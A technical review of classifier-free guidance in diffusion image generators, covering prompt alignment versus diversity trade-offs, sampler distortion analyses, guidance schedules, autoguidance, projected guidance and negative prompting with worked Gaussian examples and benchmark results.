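The distinction between the model's conditional distribution and the real one disappears with exact denoisers, but it matters a good deal with trained networks. In Ho and Salimans' experiments, a little guidance brought generated images closer to real ones, as measured by FID, whereas perception cost rises as soon as s exceeds 0. Metzer and colleagues' claim that stronger alignment always reduces naturalness is therefore proved for an ideal model, but need not hold for images from a trained one.

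KL divergence also measures only changes in probability, whether they come from garish colours or the loss of a good composition, and not whether a viewer would notice or mind them. It does at least track a visible change, since it ranks guidance scales in almost the same order as the kernel inception distance from unguided images.

Alignment gain has a similar limitation, because the implicit classifier responds to everything that usually accompanies a prompt. The smaller of two FLUX.2 models gained more alignment for "a photo of a zebra" than the larger one. Both models drew zebras, but the smaller model placed them in natural surroundings and the larger one placed them against plain white backgrounds. The researchers suggest that the difference in gain comes from the setting.

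### A diversity index from the same quantities

Gain and cost are both relative to the conditional distribution, so neither measures how much of the model's full range remains. Metzer and colleagues measure this with the KL divergence from the guided distribution to the unconditional one, which they call the coverage loss V. The coverage index is e^(−V). If a prompt only selected some of the model's images and kept their relative proportions, the index would equal the fraction selected.

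A specific prompt has a large coverage loss even without guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the loss was 4.0 nats for "a photo of an animal", 6.0 for a dog and 11.3 for a golden retriever. The researchers compared 41 prompts with COCO, a collection of about 118,000 captioned photographs. Halving the share of photographs that matched a prompt should add 0.69 nats to the loss, and the fitted increase was about 0.63. Prompts with similar shares could still differ by several nats.

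Guidance adds a further loss equal to the alignment gain plus the perception cost. For the corgi pictures at s = 2, this loss is 0.222 + 0.183 = 0.405 nats, which leaves 67% of the coverage the prompt had without guidance. At s = 6.5, 42% is left.

The sum includes the gain, so better adherence at a given cost always counts as lost coverage, even when guidance only removes pictures that don't match the prompt. Coverage also falls when a distribution moves without narrowing, as with the two bell curves. The index alone is therefore not enough to show that guidance has reduced useful variety.

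For 28 of 30 ImageNet classes, ranking the guidance strengths s by coverage loss gave the same order as ranking them by Vendi score. Predicting which classes would lose the most variety was harder. Across 100 classes, the rank correlation between coverage loss and the loss in Vendi score was 0.75 to 0.79 for samples from the tilted distribution, but only 0.46 to 0.53 for ordinary guided samples.

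## What guided samplers actually produce

A guided sampler uses a tilted score at every noise level, but its finished images generally do not follow the tilted distribution. This mismatch arises even with a perfect network, so at least part of the shortfall that Metzer and colleagues measured against their frontier comes from the method itself.

### Tilting after the noise

An ordinary diffusion sampler works because the distributions it moves through all come from the same clean images, with less noise at each step. To finish at the tilted distribution, it would need the scores of distributions made by tilting the clean image distribution and then adding noise. Guidance instead starts with noisy versions of the conditional and unconditional distributions and tilts those. Chen and colleagues point out that the guided score is also generally not the score of the distribution that the guided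 samples follow partway through.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the difference. Suppose all the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the data that match the prompt follow one with mean m and variance 0.25, and s = 2. The tilted distribution is proportional to p(x|c)³ / p(x)². Multiplying bell curves adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), and raising a curve to a power multiplies its precision by that power. The tilted precision is therefore 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10, so the variance is 0.10, and the mean is 3 × 4 × m / 10 = 1.2m.

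A common alternative to the mixing formula used earlier adds noise of variance t without shrinking the data. At t = 1, the tilted data then have mean 1.2m and variance 1.10. Guidance instead tilts two noisy curves with variances of 1.25 and 2. The result has precision 3/1.25 − 2/2 = 1.4, so its variance is 0.71, and its mean is 1.71m. At this noise level, the guided score pulls samples towards a point too far out and holds them too tightly around it.

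The centre of this pull is at 3m · (1 + t) / (2.5 + t). It starts near 3m when the noise is heavy and reaches 1.2m only when the noise is gone. Ventura and colleagues describe a guided sample as chasing a moving target. Where the sample ends up depends on how closely it can follow the target, which varies between samplers.

### Stochastic and deterministic samplers

Without guidance, a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step and one that adds none produce the same distribution, provided the steps are small. Bradley and Nakkiran proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that this equivalence can fail under guidance, and that neither sampler need produce the tilted distribution. They solved a case in which both bell curves have the same mean. Ventura and colleagues' formulas for the stochastic sampler also cover different means. With an overall variance of 1 and a conditional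 variance of v, they give

mean = m · (1 − v^(s+1)) / (1 − v)

variance = v · (1 − v^(2s+1)) / ((2s + 1) · (1 − v))

For v = 0.25 and s = 2, the mean is 1.31m and the variance is 0.067.

The deterministic result needs a short derivation. This sampler moves along half the guided score, so as t changes, the distance D between two samples obeys

dD/dt = ½ · (3/(0.25 + t) − 2/(1 + t)) · D

In the solution, D² stays proportional to (0.25 + t)³ / (1 + t)². At a very high starting noise level T, this ratio is approximately T, which is also the variance of the starting noise. The final variance is therefore the ratio's value at t = 0, which is 0.25³, or about 0.016. In general, the final variance is v · v^s, so every extra unit of guidance multiplies it by v. Solving the same dynamics for the mean gives 1.5m.

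| Distribution | Mean at s = 2 | Variance at s = 2 | Variance at s = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | m | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tilted | 1.2m | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| Stochastic sampler | 1.31m | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| Deterministic sampler | 1.5m | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

Both samplers overshoot the mean of the tilted distribution, and their samples vary less than that distribution does. At s = 6.5, which corresponds to the common guidance scale of 7.5, the deterministic sampler produces almost the same value every time.

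Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers produce similar images in practice, and leave the reason open. In one of their tests, with three clusters of data, the outputs became more alike when the clusters were wider and overlapped more. The earlier example proves that the samplers can differ, but it is a poor guide to how much they differ on real images.

Guidance does produce the tilted distribution when the two bell curves have the same width, as in the shifted pair from the previous section. The conditional and unconditional scores then differ by the same amount everywhere, so it makes no difference whether the noise comes before or after the tilting.

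### Denoising and sharpening

Bradley and Nakkiran also worked out what the stochastic sampler does at each step. Write C for the conditional score and D for the conditional score minus the unconditional one. A deterministic sampler moves along half the score, whereas a stochastic sampler moves along the whole score and adds fresh noise. With guidance, the whole score is C + sD, which splits into two halves:

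C + sD = ½C + ½(C + 2sD)

The term ½C is an unguided, deterministic denoising step towards the conditional distribution. The rest, together with the fresh noise, is a step of Langevin dynamics, the random walk that Metzer and colleagues used to sample the tilted distribution. Here the walk follows the score of a noisy tilted distribution with extra strength 2s. Guided sampling therefore alternates between denoising and sharpening, and the sharpening is twice as strong as the nominal setting. The equivalence is exact only for infinitely small steps, and it doesn't cover the deterministic sampler.

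The doubling accounts for most of the extra narrowing in the Gaussian example. Tilting with an extra strength of 4 instead of 2 gives a mean of 1.25m and a variance of 0.0625, close to the stochastic sampler's 1.31m and 0.067. The remaining difference arises because the walk takes only one step at each noise level, which is too few for it to settle, so some of the overshoot from noisier levels remains at the end.

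Bradley and Nakkiran checked the equivalence on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. An explicit denoise-and-sharpen sampler, with its strength set by the theory, produced pictures that looked about as strongly guided as those from the ordinary sampler. More Langevin steps at each level tended to improve image quality, sometimes enough to give good pictures without guidance. This suggests that guidance improves image quality partly by compensating for errors made during sampling.

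For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact expression:

output(x) ∝ tilted(x) · exp(−½ · w(w − 1) · ∫ g² · |D|² dt)

The integral runs along the path that ends at x, and g² is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The exponential makes a sample rarer if its path crosses regions where the conditional and unconditional scores differ greatly. In the Gaussian example, this penalty adds 54 to the tilted precision of 10, giving 64, which is again a variance of about 0.016.

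Jiang and Ma tested the expression on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The unconditional distribution gave all ten the same probability, and the conditional distribution gave four neighbouring points twice the probability of the others. Tilting treats the four preferred points identically, so they should remain equally common at any scale. In 200,000 deterministic samples they did not:

| Scale w | Rarest preferred point relative to the commonest |
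|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.10 |

The observed frequencies were within about 2% of the predicted ones in total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently. The two points that nearly disappeared were at the ends of the preferred group, next to points that the condition disfavours. So a valid output can become rare because of its neighbours, even when the implicit classifier rates it as highly as any other.

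### Samples at the edge of a class

A similar effect can push samples to the outer boundary of a class. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies two classes on a line, one on an interval to the right of zero and the other on its mirror image to the left. The classes don't overlap, so the implicit classifier assigns the right-hand class a probability of 1 everywhere in its interval. Tilting therefore leaves that class's distribution unchanged for any value of s.

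Deterministic guided sampling nevertheless changes the output a great deal. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, with exact scores and large s, almost every sample lands close to the outer end of the interval, as far as possible from the other class. The probability of an exception falls exponentially with s. The strip guaranteed to contain these samples narrows much more slowly. Its width is proportional to 1/√(ln s), so raising s from 10 to 10,000 only halves it.

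Guidance pushes the sample away from the other class early in sampling, when the two classes overlap under heavy noise and their scores therefore differ. The sample overshoots the outer end of its interval, and as the noise falls, the score pulls it back to the nearest valid point. If the classes are bell curves instead of intervals, there is no boundary to return to. For two such curves centred at 1 and −1, almost all samples guided to the right end up beyond √s.

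This excursion also makes strong guidance sensitive to network errors. In another theorem, Chidambaram and colleagues show that for any average score error above zero, there are data distributions and score estimates with at most that error for which strong enough guidance almost always produces samples outside the data altogether. Greater accuracy offers little protection in these cases, because the guidance strength required grows only roughly as √(ln ln(1/error)). It increases by less than half when the error falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Strongly guided samples pass through regions that noisy training data rarely reach, and errors there hardly affect the average. The theorem concerns specially constructed errors, so a particular trained network may tolerate much more guidance.

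Mild guidance can also help when the network is inaccurate. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution with one dominant cluster and eleven minor ones, and stopped training early. The network had learned the scores well near the dominant cluster and poorly elsewhere. Without guidance, samples away from that cluster were inaccurate. At a scale of 3, nearly all samples gathered around it, and the network's output came closer to that of exact scores. Together, the two results may explain why FID improves under weak guidance and worsens as guidance gets stronger. Weak guidance may keep samples where the network is accurate, and stronger guidance may push them past that region.

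It is less clear how far the boundary result extends beyond a line. A class with others on every side presumably has no outer edge for guidance to push towards. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses many classes in many dimensions and finds that samples gather at the edge only for "surface classes", which include both classes when there are just two on a line. Bradley and Nakkiran's three-cluster test fits this account, because the deterministic output was symmetric for the middle cluster and lopsided for the outer ones.

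Samples may also concentrate around a typical image instead of an extreme one. Pfrommer and colleagues, in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that the usual toy models have the wrong structure. Those models give each class one simple cluster and use a more complicated unconditional distribution, although unconditional networks produce worse images than conditional ones. Their own model reverses this. Its conditional distribution has several clusters, and its unconditional distribution is a single bell curve with the same shape as each cluster and a centre equally far from all of theirs.

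For this case they derive the output of deterministic guidance exactly. Guidance stretches the clusters away from the overall mean by a factor of w. It also gives more weight to samples near the output that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero. This weighting has a limit, so clusters farther from that point need not disappear as w grows.

The researchers tested the prediction on FLUX Klein 9B with prompts whose unguided images split almost evenly between two kinds, such as an animal facing left or right. To find the favoured kind, they removed only the coarse structure of the starting noise, because starting from pure zeros gave distorted pictures. Across 512 starting noises, the favoured kind became more common as the guidance scale rose, but the other kind still appeared even at high scales. The same mechanism may explain why the pictures of a corgi in space converged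 on one pose.

### Many dimensions and many classes

Most of these proofs concern data with one or two dimensions, but images have thousands. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that the distortion occurs largely because the dimension is low. They analyse two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions, using exact scores and a stochastic sampler, with the distance between the class centres growing in proportion to √d.

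The argument depends on when a sample's class is settled, an event physicists call speciation. The unconditional score is an average of the scores of all the classes, weighted by how probable each class is given the current noisy sample. Once the class is settled, it has nearly all the weight. The difference between the unconditional score and that class's conditional score is then almost zero, so guidance toward that class has almost no further effect at any usual strength.

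Before that point, guidance pushes the sample towards its class faster than usual. But in high dimensions, the ordinary pull of the class soon becomes so strong that guided and unguided paths merge again before commitment. As d goes to infinity, the output approaches the correct conditional distribution for any fixed s. At finite d, the mean overshoots by a relative amount of order 1/√d, and the variance shrinks. In simulations at s = 20, the spread of the guided samples along the line through the two class centres was 0.83 of its correct value with 5 dimensions and 1.00 with 200.

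If the theory of Pavasovic and colleagues described image generators accurately, guidance would have almost no effect on finished images, good or bad. They acknowledge that diversity falls in practice and that their theory can't explain why guidance improves images. They suspect that imperfect networks are the explanation.

Ventura and colleagues reach a different conclusion by letting the number of classes grow with the dimension. Their data consist of M bell-shaped clusters with randomly placed centres, where

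M = e^(βd)

If M grows more slowly than exponentially, β shrinks towards zero as d increases. Samples then commit to a class at ever higher noise levels, and the rest of the sampling process brings them to the right distribution. The distortion vanishes, as it does for two classes. If β stays fixed, samples commit late or never, and the distortion remains however large d becomes.

When samples never commit to a cluster, the clusters merge into what looks like one broad Gaussian. Ventura and colleagues' formulas for the mean and variance then reduce to those of the Gaussian example, applied in every dimension. At small β, samples do commit and the distortion is weak. The distortion first grows with guidance strength and then declines, because stronger guidance also makes samples commit earlier.

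The two theories therefore agree about a few well-separated classes, but they disagree about whether text prompts resemble that case. Pavasovic and colleagues extend their account to text by treating each prompt-image pair as its own tiny cluster. That makes the number of clusters enormous, and Ventura and colleagues find distortion under that condition. Simulations with two, four and eight classes in an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), also point toward distortion, since the difference between the two scores became larger and lasted longer as the number of classes rose.

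The predicted distortion depends on how many independent ways images vary and how many prompts count as separate classes, and nobody has established either number. As a rough example, twenty details with ten options each allow 10²⁰ descriptions. If each counts as a separate class and images vary in 1,000 independent ways, β is about 0.05, which is small enough for the theory to predict weak distortion. If images vary in only 100 ways, β is about 0.5, and the theory predicts much greater distortion.

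Overlap between prompts is probably a better reason to expect distortion. A picture of a corgi on a beach also fits "dog", "animal" and "beach", so these prompts are far from the well-separated classes that Pavasovic and colleagues assume. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes results where nested classes separate one after another during sampling. A sample might be fixed as "animal" under heavy noise and as "corgi" only much later. Guidance towards "corgi" would then stay active after the broader class was fixed, leaving less sampling time for its effects to fade.

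Text prompts therefore seem closer to the case with many overlapping classes, where distortion persists, but the evidence is indirect. Ventura and colleagues say only that text-to-image models "possibly" approach this regime. Their theory replaces the influence of the other classes with its average. Their simulations agree with it increasingly well as d rises, but exponential growth in the number of classes limits how large a d they can simulate.

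Measurements on real models can't yet settle the question. The loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits the theory, but tilting alone or network errors could also cause it. Metzer and colleagues found that guidance moved images of zebras much further from the unguided distribution than tilting required, even though ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. Having few classes evidently doesn't prevent distortion in a trained model, either because the classes overlap or because the network's scores are inexact.

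## Ways to keep diversity under guidance

For a given KL divergence from the base model, no method can gain more alignment than the tilted distribution. Ordinary guidance gains less, so some of the diversity it loses may be recoverable.

Weakening guidance also makes images more varied, so a fair test compares methods at equal adherence to the prompt. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found a similar problem in measuring image quality, because scoring models trained on human preferences tend to give higher scores to images made with strong guidance. On Stable Diffusion XL, one such score for "an astronaut riding a horse" rose from 31.5 to 32.6 as the guidance scale went from 5.5 to 20, even though the image got worse. The paper calculated an effective guidance scale for each method from how far its update moves along the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, then compared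 the method with ordinary guidance at that scale. The win rates of all eight methods fell, including a decoy designed to raise scores without improving images.

### Guiding only the middle steps

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) uses guidance only at middle noise levels and plain conditional sampling elsewhere. In a one-dimensional example with two clusters and exact scores, applying guidance with a scale of 6 at every step made samples drift away from the data early on, and one cluster almost disappeared. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restored that cluster. Turning it off at low noise levels changed little but saved computation.

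On ImageNet at 512 × 512, the best interval for their largest model covered only 6 of 32 steps. FID fell from 1.81 to 1.40, and the best guidance scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0. Recall improved while precision stayed about the same, so the gain came mainly from greater variety. The researchers chose the interval and scale that gave the lowest FID, which could overstate the benefit. But the best interval for a smaller model, EDM2-S, stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps, and FID improved by a similar amount each time.

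Chen and colleagues also checked adherence by measuring how often a classifier recognised the requested class. With each method at its lowest-FID setting on EDM2-S, interval guidance raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% and recall from 0.717 to 0.747. Both also rose slightly on DiT-XL/2. The extra variety therefore did not come from following the class less closely.

The result for text prompts is less favourable. Jiang and Ma tested a fixed interval on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight sampling steps. The CLIP score with the interval did not exceed 30.95 at any guidance scale they tried, while constant guidance reached 31.38. Limiting guidance can therefore prevent the model from matching the prompt as closely as it otherwise could, at least with so few steps and an untuned interval.

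### Early and late guidance

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation for why timing matters. They assume that the images for a prompt form several clusters, and they divide sampling into three stages:

1. Under heavy noise, the clusters blur together. Guidance pushes every sample towards their weighted average, multiplied by the scale w.
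2. As the noise falls, the clusters separate and attract nearby samples. Some starting points still lead to the weaker clusters at any scale, but the first stage has left few samples there.
3. Near the end, guidance pulls samples tightly towards the centre of whichever cluster they have reached.

Early guidance should therefore reduce global variety, such as differences in layout, and late guidance should reduce variety in fine details.

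To test the first prediction, Jin and colleagues generated pictures of a clean bathroom. Strong early guidance produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and palettes. To test the second, they started several images from the same noise and added small random changes partway through. The mean squared difference between the finished images was 0.0103 under constant weak guidance and 0.0025 when guidance became strong late. Both results fit the theory, but each comes from only one prompt.

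Jin and colleagues also tested a schedule that makes guidance strongest in the middle of sampling. With 10 sampling steps, constant guidance at a scale of 3 and the schedule at a scale of 5 had nearly equal CLIP scores, 0.320 and 0.319. The schedule had a higher diversity score, 1.158 against 1.066, and a slightly better FID. At a scale of 9 with 20 steps, CLIP scores were again nearly equal, but the schedule's diversity score was only slightly higher, 1.231 against 1.201. The diversity score is also questionable. At 10 steps it did not fall when constant guidance rose from 3 to 9, possibly because distortions in the images raise the score.

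### Derived and learned schedules

Jiang and Ma derived a schedule from their formula for the deterministic sampler's output. In that formula, the rate β at which the forward process adds noise multiplies the effect of guidance. Because β is about 200 times larger at the noisy end than at the clean end, constant guidance acts disproportionately early. Their schedule compensates for this:

s at each step = C · (nominal s) · (1 − α) · √α / β

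Dividing by β removes the imbalance. The factor √α weakens guidance when the image is mostly noise, and 1 − α weakens it near the end of sampling, where errors in the score are largest. The constant C keeps the average strength at its nominal value.

On the circle of ten points, a version without the 1 − α factor preserved diversity much better than constant guidance. At a nominal scale of 9, the rarest preferred point was 0.81 times as common as the most common one, compared with 0.10 under constant guidance. The gains on images were much smaller. With eight steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, constant guidance at 7 and the schedule at 11 had nearly equal CLIP scores (31.29 and 31.27), and the schedule's images were no more varied, with a Vendi score of 5.34 compared with 5.40 for constant guidance.

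The schedule helped more at a scale of 23 with 32 steps. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, CLIP scores were equal, the Vendi score rose from 4.14 to 4.35, and colour saturation fell close to that of real photographs. Comparisons with fewer steps are less reliable because artefacts inflate the Vendi score. Under constant guidance at 23 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Vendi score was 7.20 for four-step images and 4.45 for 32-step images, although the four-step images had a far worse FID (137 against 73).

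Chen and colleagues instead learned a separate guidance strength for each sampling step. Their program runs the sampler, estimates how each strength affects the KL divergence from the output to a tilted distribution, adjusts the strengths slightly and repeats. It needs no real images or evaluation scores. On DiT-XL/2, accuracy rose from 84.9% under constant guidance to 85.7%, but recall fell from 0.704 to 0.691. This fall is unsurprising because the tilted distribution is usually narrower than the conditional distribution. On EDM2-S, recall rose to 0.743, about the same as with interval guidance.

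Researchers disagree about how strong guidance should be late in sampling. *C²FG* (2026) proposes increasing it exponentially towards the end, where the conditional and unconditional scores differ most. Chen and colleagues object that this difference determines how much guidance improves adherence, but not how much it reduces coverage. The best schedule may also depend on the subject. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025), the learned weights stayed positive over a wider interval for paintbrushes than for other classes.

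### Negative guidance near the end

Ventura and colleagues argue that schedules with only positive extra strength cannot prevent narrowing. The earlier Gaussian example, with a conditional variance of 0.25, shows why. If the extra strength s(t) varies with the noise variance t, solving the deterministic sampler's equation gives

final variance = 0.25 · exp(−∫ s(t) · k(t) dt), where k(t) = 1/(0.25 + t) − 1/(1 + t)

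Because k(t) is always positive, the output narrows whenever the guidance strength s is positive and can widen again only when s is negative. Ventura and colleagues therefore propose starting with strong guidance and lowering s below zero near the end.

In the Gaussian example, setting s = 2 while t is above 1 and s = −1 afterwards gives a variance of 0.24 and a mean of 1.59m, compared with 0.016 and 1.5m under constant guidance at s = 2. The period of negative guidance restores almost all the spread and leaves the mean further out than constant guidance does. If it lasts too long, however, the mean falls back.

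Ventura and colleagues have shown this only for Gaussian data with exact scores, and it may not work as well on images for two reasons. First, each class in their theory is a single bell curve, so strong early guidance can't eliminate separate clusters within a class. In images, Jin and colleagues found that strong early guidance reduces global variety. Second, negative s gives more weight to the unconditional prediction, which is often poor. For example, one ImageNet model had an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them.

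### A weaker model as the reference

Those two FID values come from Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, who replaced the unconditional prediction altogether. Their method, autoguidance, uses a smaller or less-trained version of the same model and gives both versions the same prompt:

guided prediction = weak + w · (strong − weak)

Karras and colleagues argue that networks with limited capacity spread probability too widely, because training penalises them heavily for missing any example. A weaker version of the model makes similar but larger errors, so moving away from its prediction, a method called autoguidance, should correct some of the stronger model's errors. Where the two predictions agree, guidance has almost no effect. Because both models receive the same prompt, autoguidance also pushes much less towards typical images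 than ordinary guidance, which compares predictions with and without the prompt. In a two-dimensional test with branching data, ordinary guidance left whole branches without samples, while autoguidance removed outliers and kept the branches.

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" tests its explanation by damaging a trained model with dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network. Dropout of 5% worsened FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and 10% worsened it to 15.00. Guiding the 5% model with the 10% model brought FID back to 2.55. With undamaged models, autoguidance reached an FID of 1.25 on ImageNet at 512 × 512, lower than the 1.40 from interval guidance.

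Error correction may not fully explain why guidance improves samples. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) reports that guidance at practical scales improves samples even though it makes the network's estimate of the average clean image less accurate. The paper attributes the improvement to guidance restoring variance that averaged predictions lack.

Autoguidance also does not fully replace ordinary guidance. It should improve prompt adherence only to the extent that the weaker model follows the prompt less well than the main model, so users who want a closer match may still need some ordinary guidance. It requires a suitable weaker model, but *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) avoids training one by running the same network a second time with dropout switched on.

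### Projecting the guidance update

*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces adaptive projected guidance, which changes the direction of the update. The method takes the difference between the clean images implied by the conditional and unconditional predictions, and splits it into a part parallel to the conditional image and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part mostly increases saturation by making existing values more extreme, while the perpendicular part accounts for most of the improvement in quality.

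For example, if a conditional image consists of two numbers, (1, 0), and the difference is (0.1, 0.1), ordinary guidance at s = 6.5 gives (1.65, 0.65). Removing the part of the difference parallel to the image gives (1, 0.65), which keeps the new content and leaves the original value at 1.

The same idea works with autoguidance. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), the parallel part made up 50% to 60% of the length of the update. With that part removed, images became oversaturated at a guidance scale between 2.5 and 3, rather than at about 2.

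Projection seems to improve colour more reliably than diversity. It improved recall in the original experiments, but in Jin and colleagues' test at a guidance scale of 5, projected and ordinary guidance had the same CLIP score (0.322) and similar diversity scores (1.115 and 1.101, respectively). *CACFG* (2026) compared projection with other methods over a range of guidance strengths. Projection consistently gave the lowest saturation, but it needed tuning for each model, and no method was best overall.

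### Better starting noise

Li and colleagues change the starting noise and keep the guidance rule as it is. Their method, DivIn (diversity-inducing initialization), measures the distance U between the clean images implied by the conditional and unconditional predictions at the first step. A large U suggests that guidance will pull different starting points towards the same result. Across 1,000 prompts, those with higher average U tended to have lower Vendi scores (rank correlation −0.4).

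DivIn samples starting noise from the usual Gaussian distribution multiplied by exp(−τU), where τ sets how strongly it avoids large values of U. It approximates this with Langevin dynamics, usually in a single step:

new z = z − η · (τ · ∇U + z) + √(2η) · fresh noise

Here η is the step size. The gradient of U moves the noise away from regions of strong guidance, while the other terms keep it close to ordinary Gaussian noise. When Li and colleagues removed the fresh noise, most of the advantage over an earlier deterministic method disappeared.

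On ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, DivIn raised the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69 and recall from 0.503 to 0.569, while precision fell only from 0.833 to 0.825. Generation took about 3% longer. The improvement was much smaller for text prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Li and colleagues also tested CADS (condition-annealed diffusion sampling) in that setting, which increases variety by adding Gaussian noise to the encoded prompt. The last column shows scores from ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences.

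| Method | Vendi score, out of 4 | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 1.803 | 34.04 | 0.544 |
| DivIn | 1.864 | 34.01 | 0.534 |
| CADS | 1.884 | 33.97 | 0.537 |
| Interval guidance | 1.964 | 33.92 | 0.521 |
| Interval guidance with DivIn | 1.973 | 33.95 | 0.501 |

At nearly equal CLIP scores, interval guidance increased the Vendi score almost three times as much as DivIn did. Adding DivIn to interval guidance made no clear difference, since the further increase of 0.009 is smaller than the variation between runs.

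## Negative prompts

Many image generators have a second text box for a negative prompt, which names what the picture should not contain, such as "mustache", "glasses" or "blurry". At every sampling step, the network makes a prediction for the negative prompt and the sampler subtracts it. This doesn't change the model's weights.

### Two formulas

The usual version puts the negative prompt where the guidance formula had the empty prompt:

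guided prediction = negative + w · (prompt − negative)

Some samplers keep the unconditional prediction as the starting point, or anchor, and use the negative prompt only in the difference:

guided prediction = unconditional + w · (prompt − negative)

Researchers call both formulas negative prompting. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the first subtracts 6.5 times the negative prediction and the second subtracts 7.5 times, so they often behave alike.

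The choice of anchor matters when the two predictions in the brackets are close together. In the single-pixel example, the network predicted noise of 0.5 without a prompt and 0.4 with one. If it also predicts 0.4 for the negative prompt, the difference is zero and w has no effect. The first formula then returns 0.4, the prediction for the negative prompt, so the sampler takes an ordinary step towards the unwanted concept. The second returns 0.5, the prediction without a prompt.

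Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, prove that the distance between the guided prediction and its anchor is always w times the gap between the two predictions, so the push fades gradually as the gap closes. They prefer the unconditional anchor because it is a more neutral endpoint. However, it discards the user's request along with the unwanted concept, and unconditional images can still contain that concept at its usual frequency.

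### Why subtraction does not mean "not"

Without a positive prompt, subtraction is ordinary guidance with a negative scale:

guided prediction = unconditional − λ · (negative − unconditional)

Here λ is the strength of the subtraction. By the same algebra as before, the nominal target is p(x)/p(c|x)^λ, where c is now the unwanted concept. Dividing by p(c|x)^λ favors images that are as unlike the concept as possible, although "not c" only requires the concept to be absent. With λ = 1, for example, an image with p(c|x) = 0.001 gets ten times the weight of an image with p(c|x) = 0.01, even though neither shows the concept.

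Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that this target may not be a probability distribution. In the earlier bell-curve example, the data as a whole have mean 0 and variance 1, and the unwanted concept has variance 0.25 and, in this case, mean 1. At λ = 1, the target is proportional to p(x)²/p(x|c), and its precision is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. Because the precision is negative, the density grows without limit in both directions, and no constant can make it add up to 1. In this example, the target stops being a valid distribution once λ reaches 1/3.

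A sampler will still produce an output. The last row of the table gives the solution to the deterministic sampler's equation for this case. The row above it applies when the concept makes up a tenth of the data.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0 | 1 |
| Unwanted concept | 1 | 0.25 |
| Everything except the concept | −0.11 | 0.96 |
| Samples from static subtraction, λ = 1 | −2.42 | 4 |

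Removing the concept should barely move the distribution, but half the samples fall below −2.42, where fewer than 1% of the data lie. Koulischer and colleagues caution that such a severe failure in one dimension may not carry over to images, and negative prompts clearly work some of the time.

Actual exclusion multiplies by the probability that the concept is absent:

target = p(x) · (1 − p(c|x)) / Z

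This can always be normalised, because the multiplier never exceeds 1. Its score follows from the chain rule:

∇ log(1 − p(c|x)) = −[p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] · ∇ log p(c|x)

The last gradient is the same difference of scores that static subtraction uses, so exclusion only requires replacing the constant λ with the weight p/(1 − p). This weight is close to zero for an image unrelated to the concept and very large for one that clearly shows it. Static subtraction, by contrast, tends to push hardest on images that are already far from the concept, because close to the concept p(c|x) is nearly flat at 1 and its gradient is small.

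Suppose the unwanted concept is "gun", and a model produces landscapes (clean), people holding power drills (ambiguous) and people holding guns (offending).

| Images | Original share | p(c\|x) | Weight p/(1 − p) | Static subtraction, λ = 1 | Exclusion | Exclusion, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 96.4% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.2% | 22.7% | 21.5% |
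| Offending | 20% | 0.9 | 9 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Static subtraction removes nearly all the guns but also most of the drills, raising the ratio of landscapes to drills from 3 to 30. Exclusion keeps that ratio close to its original value but leaves more guns. This trade-off is avoidable, because squaring the factor 1 − p(c|x) leaves fewer guns than static subtraction does and still keeps the drills.

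### Adjusting the push to the image

Exclusion requires a value for p(c|x) at every step, and a diffusion model supplies only scores. Koulischer and colleagues estimate the probability as sampling proceeds, in a method they call Dynamic Negative Guidance. It starts from a low guess, such as 1%. At each step, the unconditional prediction and the concept's prediction both imply where the noisy image should move next, at μ and μ_c. The sampler then checks which forecast was closer to the image x that it actually reached:

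new log p = old log p − (‖x − μ_c‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / (2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the fresh noise. If the concept's forecast was closer, the estimate rises and the push gets stronger. In practice, the method shrinks this update to about a fifth of its size to damp random fluctuations, and sometimes adds a small constant to raise the estimate.

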